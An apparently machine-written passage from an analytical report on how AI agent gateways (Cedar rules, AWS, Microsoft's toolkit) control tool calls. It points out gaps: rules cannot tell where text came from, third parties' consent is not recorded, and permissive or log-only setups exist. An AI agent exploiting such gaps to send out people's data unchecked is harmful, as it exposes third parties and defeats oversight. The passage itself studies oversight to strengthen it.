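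The visibility column has the fewest entries. A customer could write a Cedar rule that lets an email tool send only to certain addresses, but the rule would apply equally to a price list and to Dina's statement, because it has no record of where the text came from. Microsoft's inspection of responses covers what reaches the agent, but not who sees what the agent sends.

The consent column lists only approvals from the user or from a reviewer inside the organisation. None of these accounts describes a record of agreement from an outsider like Dina. The company could keep such a record in another system and have a rule check it, but it would have to build that connection itself.

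A "per call" entry also describes what a product can do, not how a customer has set it up. AWS customers can leave the gateway in log-only mode, and Microsoft's toolkit enforces whatever rules its users write, including very permissive ones. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace an agent's action to whoever had requested it, confirm that it stayed within what they had delegated, and contest it afterwards. Operators could supply the missing rates from their gateway logs by publishing how many calls the rules refused, how many refusals were mistaken, and how many harmful calls got through.
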